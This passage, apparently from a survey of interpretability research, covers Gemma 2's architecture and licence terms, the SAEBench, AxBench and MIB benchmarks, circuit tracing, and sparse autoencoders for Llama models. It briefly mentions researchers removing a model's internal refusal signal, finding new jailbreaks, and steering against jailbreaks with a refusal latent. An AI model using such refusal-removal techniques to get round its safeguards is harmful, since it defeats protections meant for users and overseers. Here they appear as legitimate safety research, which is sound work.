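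$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Each attention block and MLP has one of these at its input and another at its output. An attention block therefore changes the stream in this way:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{post}}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{pre}}(h))\big)$$

TransformerLens can fold the input normalization's γ into the matrix that follows, as it does for GPT-2. It can't do this with the output normalization's γ, because the result is added directly to the residual stream, with no matrix in between. It can't fold that γ into the preceding matrix either, because the normalization computes its divisor from the vector before applying γ.

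The output normalisation also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in its layer. Suppose one head writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and γ is 1 throughout. The normalisation divides their sum, (3, 4), by the root mean square of its entries, 3.54, so the block adds (0.85, 1.13) to the stream. If a researcher knocks out the second head, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the block adds (1.41, 0). The first head now contributes two-thirds more, although its own output is the same. In GPT-2 small, knocking out a head doesn't change the direct contributions of the others in its layer. A researcher who assumed the same of Gemma 2 could mistake this rescaling for a backup head taking over. Holding the divisor fixed during the experiment avoids the problem.

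#### Capped logits

Gemma 2 also limits the size of its logits with the function

$$\text{capped} = c \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{raw}}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is 30 for the final logits and 50 for the match scores inside attention. Small values hardly change, so a raw logit of 10 becomes 9.6. Large ones shrink a lot, and 20 and 30 become 17.5 and 22.8. The gap between those two falls from 10 to 5.4.

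In Gemma 2, the direct contributions of heads and MLPs therefore add up to the raw logits, but not to the final logits as they do in GPT-2 small. A component that adds 1 to a raw logit may add almost 1 to the capped logit or much less, depending on what the other components have added. For the same reason, TransformerLens has to skip another of its usual simplifications, which is to shift all the logits so that their average is zero. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged in GPT-2 but would change them in a model with capped logits.

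#### Vocabulary and attention span

Google gave Gemma 2 the same vocabulary as its large Gemini models, to suit many languages. The embedding table holds 590 million parameters, or 23% of the model, which is why a model called "2B" has 2.6 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's token lists are based on a table of every latent's direct effect on every output token. For a single 16K SAE, such a table has 4.2 billion entries.

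Gemma 2's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits. The greater-than task depends on GPT-2's tokenizer splitting "1732" into "17" and "32". Gemma 2 predicts only one digit at a time, so researchers who want to repeat the experiment have to redesign it.

The alternating attention span matters only when researchers study long documents. Half of the layers can attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, but on shorter texts they behave like the others. The IOI sentences are under 30 tokens long, and Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens.

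### Two licences

Google DeepMind released the SAEs under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 is covered by Google's own terms. An SAE is of little use without the model it was trained on, so in practice researchers have to accept both sets of terms.

Google calls Gemma an "open model" and does not claim that it is open source. *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) uses the term for models whose weights are free to download but whose conditions vary. The April 2024 version of the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers Gemma 2, allows research, modification and publication, and Google claims no rights over the text that the model generates. The restrictions apply mainly to sharing. Anyone who passes on Gemma, or a "Model Derivative" of it, has to include a copy of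 the terms, mark any changed files, and bind the next user to Google's list of prohibited uses.

A fine-tuned or edited copy of Gemma 2 is clearly a derivative, but it is less clear whether an SAE that someone outside Google trains on its activations is one. The definition includes "works based on Gemma", which could cover an SAE. It also includes models trained on Gemma's internal data to perform similarly to Gemma, which seems to fit a transcoder better. Google released its own SAEs under CC-BY-4.0, which suggests a relaxed view, but as the owner of Gemma it can license its own work however it likes.

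The list of prohibited uses could affect safety research more directly. The February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Researchers who study refusals often do something like this when they remove a model's internal signal for refusal and check whether it then answers. The policy makes an exception for scientific work only in its clause on sexual content, but the ban on circumventing filters comes under a heading about dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, which arguably doesn't cover a controlled experiment. Google DeepMind's own researchers evidently saw no conflict, since Lieberum and colleagues list finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) among the problems they hoped others would tackle with Gemma Scope.

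Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it believes breaks the terms. If Google ends a user's agreement, the user must delete every copy of the model. GPT-2's modified MIT licence and Pythia's Apache 2.0 licence don't give the developer these powers.

When the first Gemma models came out in February 2024, their terms required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed in *Gemma*. Interpretability researchers who followed that rule might have had to retrain their SAEs at each update. Google had removed the requirement by April, before it released Gemma 2. It kept the rest of the terms for Gemma 3 but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, as Willison (2026) notes in *Ornith-1.0*.

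## Benchmarks and circuit tools settle on Gemma 2 2B, 2024 to 2025

Gemma Scope made Gemma 2 2B convenient to study. In the first half of 2025, three groups published benchmarks for interpretability methods, and all three included Gemma 2 2B, which gave people developing new methods another reason to use it. In the same months, Anthropic published a new way to trace circuits, and the first public library for it launched with support for Gemma 2 2B. The benchmarks also produced some of the worst results so far for SAEs, which had been the main reason to use Gemma 2 2B.

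### Three benchmarks and their models

Until then, most people who proposed a new kind of SAE had judged it by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0. This can be badly misleading, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token by keeping a separate latent for every activation, and it would explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore scored SAEs on eight measures in *SAEBench*, most of which test whether the latents match concepts that people care about.

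One of these measures tests for feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S. Because training favors fewer active latents, a more specific latent, such as one for "snake", may also take over the first-letter information. The S latent then activates on 95% of words that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Another measure automates the SHIFT experiment of Marks and colleagues. It switches off a few latents, usually 20, and checks whether a biased classifier stops relying on gender.

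Karvonen's team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia 160M. The most interesting design was the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| h - \hat h_{1:m} \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of group sizes. The early latents have to stay general because they must give a passable reconstruction without the specialised ones. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.

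On Pythia 160M, their advantage in the classifier test disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the model, because their tests require one that robustly represents things like spelling and professions, and a small model may not. They made Gemma 2 2B the main subject because it "better represents real-world usage".

That capability argument is plausible, but the two models also differ in training data, architecture and family, and nobody separated the effects of these differences. Whatever the cause, the ranking of SAE designs depended on the model used to test them. If researchers had kept to Pythia 160M, they would have had less reason to notice Matryoshka SAEs.

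Gemma 2 2B was too weak for part of the benchmark. One measure tests whether switching off latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge while leaving other knowledge intact, so the model must have the dangerous knowledge to begin with. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets. A larger model would have helped, but Karvonen's team had more than 200 SAEs to evaluate and wanted each evaluation to finish within one to two hours.

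The second benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. It uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the choice of model followed from the choice of SAEs. The choice of layers also fits this explanation, since the 9B experiments use layers 20 and 31, two of the three at which Gemma Scope has SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version.

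*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared a broader set of methods. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, which the team chose for their prominence in the field and to cover a range of sizes, families and capability levels. The benchmark includes GPT-2 small because researchers had studied it so much, and Qwen 2.5 because it did well for its size and few had studied it.

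### What each model can do

Before looking for circuits, Mueller's team measured each model's accuracy on its tasks. The multiple-choice questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the science questions come from grade-school exams.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
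| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Science (easy) | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Science (challenge) | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

GPT-2 small can do essentially none of the tasks here except the one that made it famous. It scored 0.06 on multiple choice, partly because it did not always answer with a letter. When Mueller's team compared only the probabilities of the four letters, the model scored 0.30, or 15 of 50 questions, while guessing would give about 0.25.

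Llama 3.1 8B scores lower on IOI than GPT-2 small, despite having over 60 times as many parameters, probably because of how the task is scored. A model gets credit in this table only if the correct name is its single most probable next token. After "Nick offered a nail to", a sensible continuation might also be "the" or "his". When Mueller and colleagues compared only the two names in the sentence, all four models scored 1.00. So the larger models do rank the correct name above the other name, but they probably rank other words first more often than GPT-2 small does. Mueller and colleagues report both scores but don't offer this explanation.

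Why does it matter if a model fails a task? There is no mechanism for success to find, and the usual measurements also stop making sense. MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference between the right answers to the original prompt and an altered one, and ∅ is the model with every component patched from the altered prompt. If GPT-2 small cannot add, its preferences hardly depend on which numbers it was given. Then *m*(*N*) and *m*(∅) are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and *f* is mostly noise. One could still ask why the model fails, but that is a different project.

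For its experiments on individual variables, MIB discards every case where the model gets the original or the altered prompt wrong. If errors on the two prompts were independent, about 92% of addition pairs would remain for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% for Gemma 2 2B, and none for GPT-2 small.

In MIB's circuit results, GPT-2 small therefore appears only under IOI. Gemma 2 2B appears under IOI, multiple choice and the easy science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B appears under every task. Gemma is absent from the arithmetic results because its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, not because it performed poorly.

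On capability alone, Llama 3.1 8B should have become the standard, but experiments on it took a lot of compute. Mueller's team found exact activation patching practical only for GPT-2 small and Qwen, so they had to use approximations such as edge attribution patching for Llama and Gemma.

The approximations worked well. MIB scores a method by the average distance between its circuits and the full model, over circuits containing a share *k* of the connections:

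$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\big|\,dk$$

On IOI, where a score of zero is perfect, randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7 on every model. The best approximate method scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small, 0.03 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B. Finding this circuit in 2022 had taken a team of people and a great deal of patching by hand. That had been a good reason to pick the smallest model available, but it had become a much weaker one.

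The preference for Gemma 2 2B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B is harder to explain by capability and compute requirements. Qwen matches Gemma on multiple choice, beats it on IOI and is close behind on science, with about a fifth of the parameters and a less restrictive licence. But MIB's SAE tests used the public suites for Gemma and Llama, and MIB reports no SAE result for Qwen.

### Circuit tracing

On 27 March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described how Anthropic finds circuits made of latents. It builds on the transcoder work of Dunefsky and colleagues, with one large change. The transcoders are cross-layer ones, so each latent can write to later MLP outputs as well as to its own layer's:

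$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z_{\ell'}$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $z_\ell$ holds the latents for that layer, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. The extra decoders are meant to shorten the circuits. If a model keeps strengthening the same concept over ten layers, ordinary transcoders need a similar latent in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one for all ten.

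Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives what Ameisen's team call a replacement model. They tested it on their own 18-layer model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but without very high confidence. The largest version predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time.

For any single prompt, they therefore correct it by adding back the error at each layer and position, and by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

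The freezing also makes everything between one latent and the next linear, so the influence of a latent *s* on a later latent *t* is just a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The first factor is how active *s* is, and the second is the sum of all the direct routes from what *s* writes to what *t* reads. A latent's input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming arrows. If "Texas" contributes 1.5, "capital" contributes 0.8 and an error term contributes −0.3, the input is 2.0. Ameisen's team call the diagram an attribution graph.

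A raw graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine in ten of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes still remain, so a researcher groups similar latents by hand into "supernodes". The team tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, claims based on it need testing on the original model. Ameisen's team did this by changing latents and observing the effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the estimated size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the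 same reasoning would give, and the team warn against reading too much into such numbers.

Because the method freezes attention, its graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended there. This is a large gap, and on prompts like those in IOI, where most of the computation determines where to attend, the graph would leave out much of what researchers want to explain.

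### The public library and the Dallas prompt

As with Anthropic's 2021 papers, outsiders could read the method but could not download the models. This time, though, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open library about two months later, in May 2025. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes attribution graphs, displays them in the interface from the original papers and lets users set latents to new values. Neuronpedia hosted a version that runs in a browser.

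The first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small relative of Llama 3.1 8B. The library needs a model with trained transcoders, and Google had already released a set for Gemma 2 2B as a small part of Gemma Scope. These were ordinary transcoders, one per layer. Ameisen and colleagues had said that the rest of their method also works with per-layer transcoders, and a cross-layer set for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents per layer would have about seven times as many parameters.

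The library's tutorial uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or had just learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

The graph shows the two-step route. Latents at the word "Dallas" feed a group that represents Texas, and latents for "capital" feed another group that makes the model name some capital city. At the end of the prompt, both groups feed latents that raise the logit of "Austin".

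Researchers test this by changing the middle step while keeping the prompt the same. They run a second prompt about Oakland to find the latents that represent California, then return to the Dallas prompt, suppress the Texas latents and activate the California ones. The model then outputs "Sacramento", which would be unexpected if it had only learned to pair Dallas with Austin. GPT-2 small was of little use for such questions because it had learned too few facts to chain together.

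Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent computations that take several steps. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tested them on a toy model built to compute logical functions in several steps, so the right circuit was known in advance. The transcoders could replace these steps with a sum of single-step computations that gave the same outputs. In the Dallas example, a "Dallas" latent can write to many layers, so it could supply "Texas" at one and "Austin" at another, and the graph would show no intermediate step. The sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut because it uses fewer latents. The post also gives preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models. Per-layer transcoders, which take less compute, may therefore be the safer choice for two-step prompts, at least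 until someone tests this on more models.

### GPT-2 small as a known answer

Goodfire returned to GPT-2 small to test whether cross-layer transcoders would recover a mechanism that people already understood. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the greater-than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The task suits transcoders, which imitate MLPs, because MLPs perform much of the computation in it. IOI would have been a poor choice because its known circuit consists of attention heads.

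The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 latents for each of the 12 layers. The formula from Barez and colleagues puts its size at about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as the model it explains. But the team used only 100 million tokens of training text, a third of what Bloom had used for each of his SAEs.

Consistent with the earlier study, many of the most influential latents raised the logits of later years, lowered those of earlier ones, and were active in ordinary text just before larger numbers. One was active before a late date written in Roman numerals.

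Other results fitted less well. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons whose effect shifted with the starting year, but Goodfire's top latent mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year was. Another had an effect only when the year was exactly 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". One influential latent promoted small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires.

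The mismatch may come from the number of prompts used. Goodfire selected its latents from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many, so some of the odd latents might drop out of a larger study. The transcoder may also break a smooth comparison into special cases that the model itself doesn't use, or the earlier account could be incomplete. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but nobody would have noticed the mismatch on a model with no earlier account.

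To test methods against a known answer, MIB includes, alongside its four language models, a small transformer that its creators trained to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified. Exact patching ranked first of all the methods on GPT-2 small but did worse than choosing connections at random on this transformer, so testing only on GPT-2 small would have picked the wrong method. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave exact patching too few examples because it runs so slowly.

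### Bad results for SAEs

AxBench was the first of the three benchmarks to appear, in January 2025, and it reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write responses expressing it and paired them with ordinary responses from Gemma. They used 144 examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

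The simplest baseline subtracts the average activation on the ordinary responses from the average on the responses with the concept:

$$w = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

One steers by adding a multiple of *w* to the residual stream, and detects the concept by checking how far an activation points along *w*. The SAE method works similarly, using the direction of the latent whose label matches the concept.

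A language model then graded each steered response from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. For example, a fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detection. The concepts came from Gemma Scope's own labels, so the comparison hardly tested concepts the SAEs had never learned.

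Mueller's team then tested whether latents are better units than the entries of an activation vector, which MIB calls neurons. They chose a variable that the model might compute, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list, and learned which entries to patch so that only this variable takes its value from another prompt. The scores below are the percentage of patches after which Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

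| Units patched | Answer position | Answer letter | City's country | City's continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions learned for the variable | 77 | 95 | 57 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 84 | 53 | 66 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 | 73 | 49 | 64 |
| The whole vector | 44 | 61 | 49 | 48 |

This comparison is harder to dismiss than AxBench because the team used labelled examples to choose both which neurons and which SAE latents to patch. The SAE still made the results slightly worse.

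Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published negative results of its own. The team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Classifiers that used a limited number of SAE latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. So did probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

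### The replies

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench, arguing that the SAEs did poorly because of how people picked and labelled the latents. With a supervised procedure for both steps, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, on the same benchmark. If that result holds up, the SAEs themselves account for less of the failure. The defence is still only partial, because prompting had beaten fine-tuning in AxBench and an SAE that needs labelled data for every concept is much less appealing.

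One SAEBench result seems to contradict MIB. A classifier limited to one input does much better with an SAE latent than with an entry of the residual stream. The two findings are compatible if the model spreads a concept over many entries of the residual stream and the SAE gathers it into a few latents. This gathering is most of what makes an SAE useful to a person trying to read a model, but MIB doesn't measure it. MIB scores whether the chosen entries carry the variable, however many there are.

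All the bad results also concern concepts that someone named beforehand. If you already know you are looking for harmful intent, and have examples, it makes sense that a method built from those examples does better. SAEs were supposed to find things nobody had thought to look for, like Goodfire's latent for opposites, and none of these benchmarks tests that. But discovery is much harder to score, and almost no benchmark could disprove the claim that SAEs are useful for it. Overall, these results weakened the case for SAEs.

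Researchers kept using Gemma 2 2B despite this criticism. Showing that SAEs fail requires SAEs good enough that poor training can't explain the failure, and Gemma Scope was the obvious place to get them. Wu's team also released large sets of concept directions for the Gemma 2 models, which gave researchers more tools for studying them. The criticism did affect the choice of method. Researchers had more reason to try a probe or a difference of averages before an SAE, and those interested in circuits turned towards transcoders. Despite its doubts, Google DeepMind went on to train another suite for Gemma 3.

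## Sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, 2024 to 2026

On the MIB benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemma 2 2B at arithmetic and school science. But Meta released it without SAEs, so researchers had to train their own. In October 2024, three months after the model came out, a team at Fudan University released SAEs for all its layers. Two months later, Goodfire offered an SAE for a single layer of the chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

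### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The team, which publishes its software as OpenMOSS, covered four places in each of the model's 32 layers: the residual stream after the layer, the attention output, the MLP output, and the step from the MLP's input to its output, for which they trained transcoders. Each place has one SAE with 32,768 latents and another with 131,072. The 256 SAEs together have about 172 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the model.

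A university group could manage this partly because, unlike Google DeepMind, it stored no activations. A token of text takes up two bytes, but its activation at one site takes up 8,192. He's team alternated between running Llama and training the SAE. Llama filled a buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and Llama refilled the buffer when half of them had been used. This way, one Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size. The drawback is that the model has to produce the same activations again for the second SAE at each site.

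The team trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset, so other groups can repeat or extend the training, which they can't do with Gemma Scope.

#### Changes to TopK

The SAEs are a variant of OpenAI's TopK design, with *k* set to 50. In the original, training resets every latent's decoder direction to length 1 after each step. Without the reset, an SAE could halve a latent's activity, double the length of its direction and get the same reconstruction, so ranking latents by activity would mean little. He and colleagues let the lengths vary and ranked latents by the size of what they add to the reconstruction:

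$$u_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Here $u_i$ is the activity of latent *i* before the selection and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. A latent with activity 2 and a direction of length 3 scores 6, so it ranks above one with activity 4 and a direction of length 1. After training, the team rescaled the weights so that every direction has length 1 again.

They also lowered *k* from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training. When they kept it at 50 throughout, some latents did not become active until about a third of the way through, and training took longer to reach the same final error.

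Finally, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training, choosing a threshold that leaves 50 latents active on average. A latent then no longer drops out just because others are stronger on the same token. The switch barely changed the reconstructions.

The new SAEs needed about 50 active latents per token, compared with about 150 for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and their reconstruction was equal or better. The benefit of the new ranking is less certain. In the team's comparison, the original TopK explained at least five percentage points less of the variance, but they suspected a bug in their implementation of TopK.

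Llama Scope's scores also can't be set beside Gemma Scope's, because the two teams define explained variance differently. He and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\|h\|_2^2}$$

whereas Lieberum and colleagues subtract the average activation in the denominator. Suppose the average accounts for half of the activations' mean squared length. An SAE that always outputs the average would then get 0.5 on the Llama Scope measure, although on Google's it would explain none of the variance.

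#### Tests on longer texts and on chat

The SAEs were trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000. He and colleagues tested them on longer texts, using 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error of an SAE in the middle of the model was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The decline was mild and had levelled off by then, but the test covered only a sixteenth of the model's full context.

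The other test used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and about 4,000 real conversations with chatbots. The residual-stream SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the chat model, except at the last layer. With the larger SAE at layer 15, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model. He and colleagues don't conclude that the SAEs suit the chat model better, because next tokens in a conversation may be easier to predict from an imperfectly reconstructed activation. As with Gemma Scope, the SAEs may still lack latents for things the model learned only in chat training.

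The larger SAEs have latents for concepts that the smaller ones lack. At layer 15, the large SAE has a latent that is active only on text about Brexit, while its nearest neighbour in the small SAE responds to historical movements in general. The team also checked a sample of latents from the small SAEs by hand and found no discernible meaning in about 10% of them.

EleutherAI also released SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. OpenMOSS, which made Llama Scope, later trained a set for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step before answering. Researchers could use Llama Scope and the newer set to compare the model's latents before and after this training.

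### Goodfire's API and weights

Goodfire began with *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, a public chat page where visitors could change the latents of Llama 3 8B during a conversation. On 23 December 2024 it launched Ember, an API for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and promised to release the SAEs behind it within weeks. It published the SAE weights on 10 January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. By February 2026 it had deprecated the API and its demo page, according to a note on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

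The SAE for the 8B model reads the residual stream at layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, while the SAE for the 70B model reads it at layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots, so they learned from the kind of text that chat models usually handle. Some latents respond to things that appear in almost every conversation, such as formatting tokens and the model's stated knowledge cutoff date. Others cover biomedicine, physics and programming in some detail.

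Ember ran the model and the SAE on Goodfire's computers. Users could search for latents by label, see how active they were on a text, and turn them up or down while the model wrote. Goodfire suggested countering jailbreaks by turning up the latent for refusal whenever a latent for a jailbreak attempt became active.

Steering with sparse autoencoder latents also made the model's answers less accurate. In one test, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and by 0.5 the whole style had changed. At 0.6 the model got the galaxy's size wrong, and at 1.0 it got many facts wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but the language model grading the answers still gave high marks because it graded only coherence and style.

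#### The missing latents

Before release, Goodfire removed dead latents as well as latents it considered harmful, and most of the harmful ones were for graphic descriptions of crimes. In total, it removed about 3.5% of the latents in the 70B model's SAE (roughly 2,300) and about 30% of those in the 8B model's. Goodfire doesn't say how many of the removed latents were dead, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful content the SAEs originally covered.

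Goodfire's deletion of some latents matters more for safety research than for most other work. A researcher who searches the SAE for the latents behind a violent answer and finds none cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept, because Goodfire may have deleted the latent. Safety researchers can ask the company for the missing latents, but they need its approval, and so does anyone who wants to check their results.

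#### After the API closed

Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them after the API closed, but Goodfire's model page had sent users to Ember for the labels. Neuronpedia already offered a substitute by then. In November 2025 it added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, as it announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It provided its own automatic labels, a page for each latent, and later steering. The service was the largest Neuronpedia had run for any model, and at first it accepted at most four prompts of 256 tokens per request.

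Researchers whose experiments relied on one of Ember's own functions had more to replace. Open weights protect a study from a company's change of plans only if the released files are enough to repeat every step.

### One layer of a large model or every layer of a small one

| | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers covered | All 26 | All 32 | 1 of 80 |
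| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream |
| Transcoders | Every layer | Every layer | None |
| Latents per SAE | 16K to 1M | 32K and 128K | 65,536 |
| Version of the model | Base | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| Training text | Unpublished | SlimPajama | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

With an SAE at one layer, a researcher can find which concepts are active there, use them to classify text, and strengthen or remove them to see how the model's answers change. This is useful for studying behaviour that only a capable chat model shows, but not for circuit analysis. If a latent for "Texas" is active at layer 50, the researcher can't tell which earlier latents produced it, because there are no latents for the layers before it.

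The suites for the smaller models allow that kind of tracing, as with the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B. Llama Scope, with transcoders for all 32 MLPs, extended it to Llama 3.1 8B, which can do arithmetic. The same would be possible for Llama 3.3 70B, but with one residual-stream SAE per layer at the size Goodfire used, those SAEs alone would have more parameters than the model.

In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with an SAE near the middle of the model that has fewer latents and a low L0, while classifiers probably do better with an SAE early or late in the model that has more latents. Because only one SAE was available, researchers had to use it for both steering and classification.

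### The hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model

A model's weights take up *Nb*/8 bytes, where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits for each.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 203 GB |

At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 GB, so the model needs at least two 80 GB graphics cards. This leaves 20 GB for everything else, of which Goodfire's SAE takes 4.3 GB. Storing the residual stream after all 80 layers takes 1.3 MB per token (80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes), or 21 GB for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens. A researcher who wants to keep all of this on the cards needs a third one.

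At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3.3 70B fits on a single GPU. Rounding every weight to one of 16 levels slightly changes the activations, so Goodfire's published SAE scores may no longer apply. Researchers who do this should check that the SAE still reconstructs the activations well.

For a funded group, the engineering is probably a bigger obstacle than the money. The model has to run across several GPUs while the researcher's code reads and changes activations on each one. At $2 an hour per GPU, two GPUs for 100 hours would cost $400.

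Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed the models used in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no open model that scores above 40% on MMLU. Much better models were already public, so they suspected that infrastructure was part of the reason. The survey can't distinguish the effect of infrastructure from a preference for small models with known circuits, and it predates both Llama 3.3 and Goodfire's SAE.

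#### Remote access

Their answer to the engineering problem has two parts. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, is a service that keeps large models loaded so that researchers can run experiments on them from a laptop. A remote experiment works like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes activations, inside a block that postpones running it.
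2. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends the graph to NDIF.
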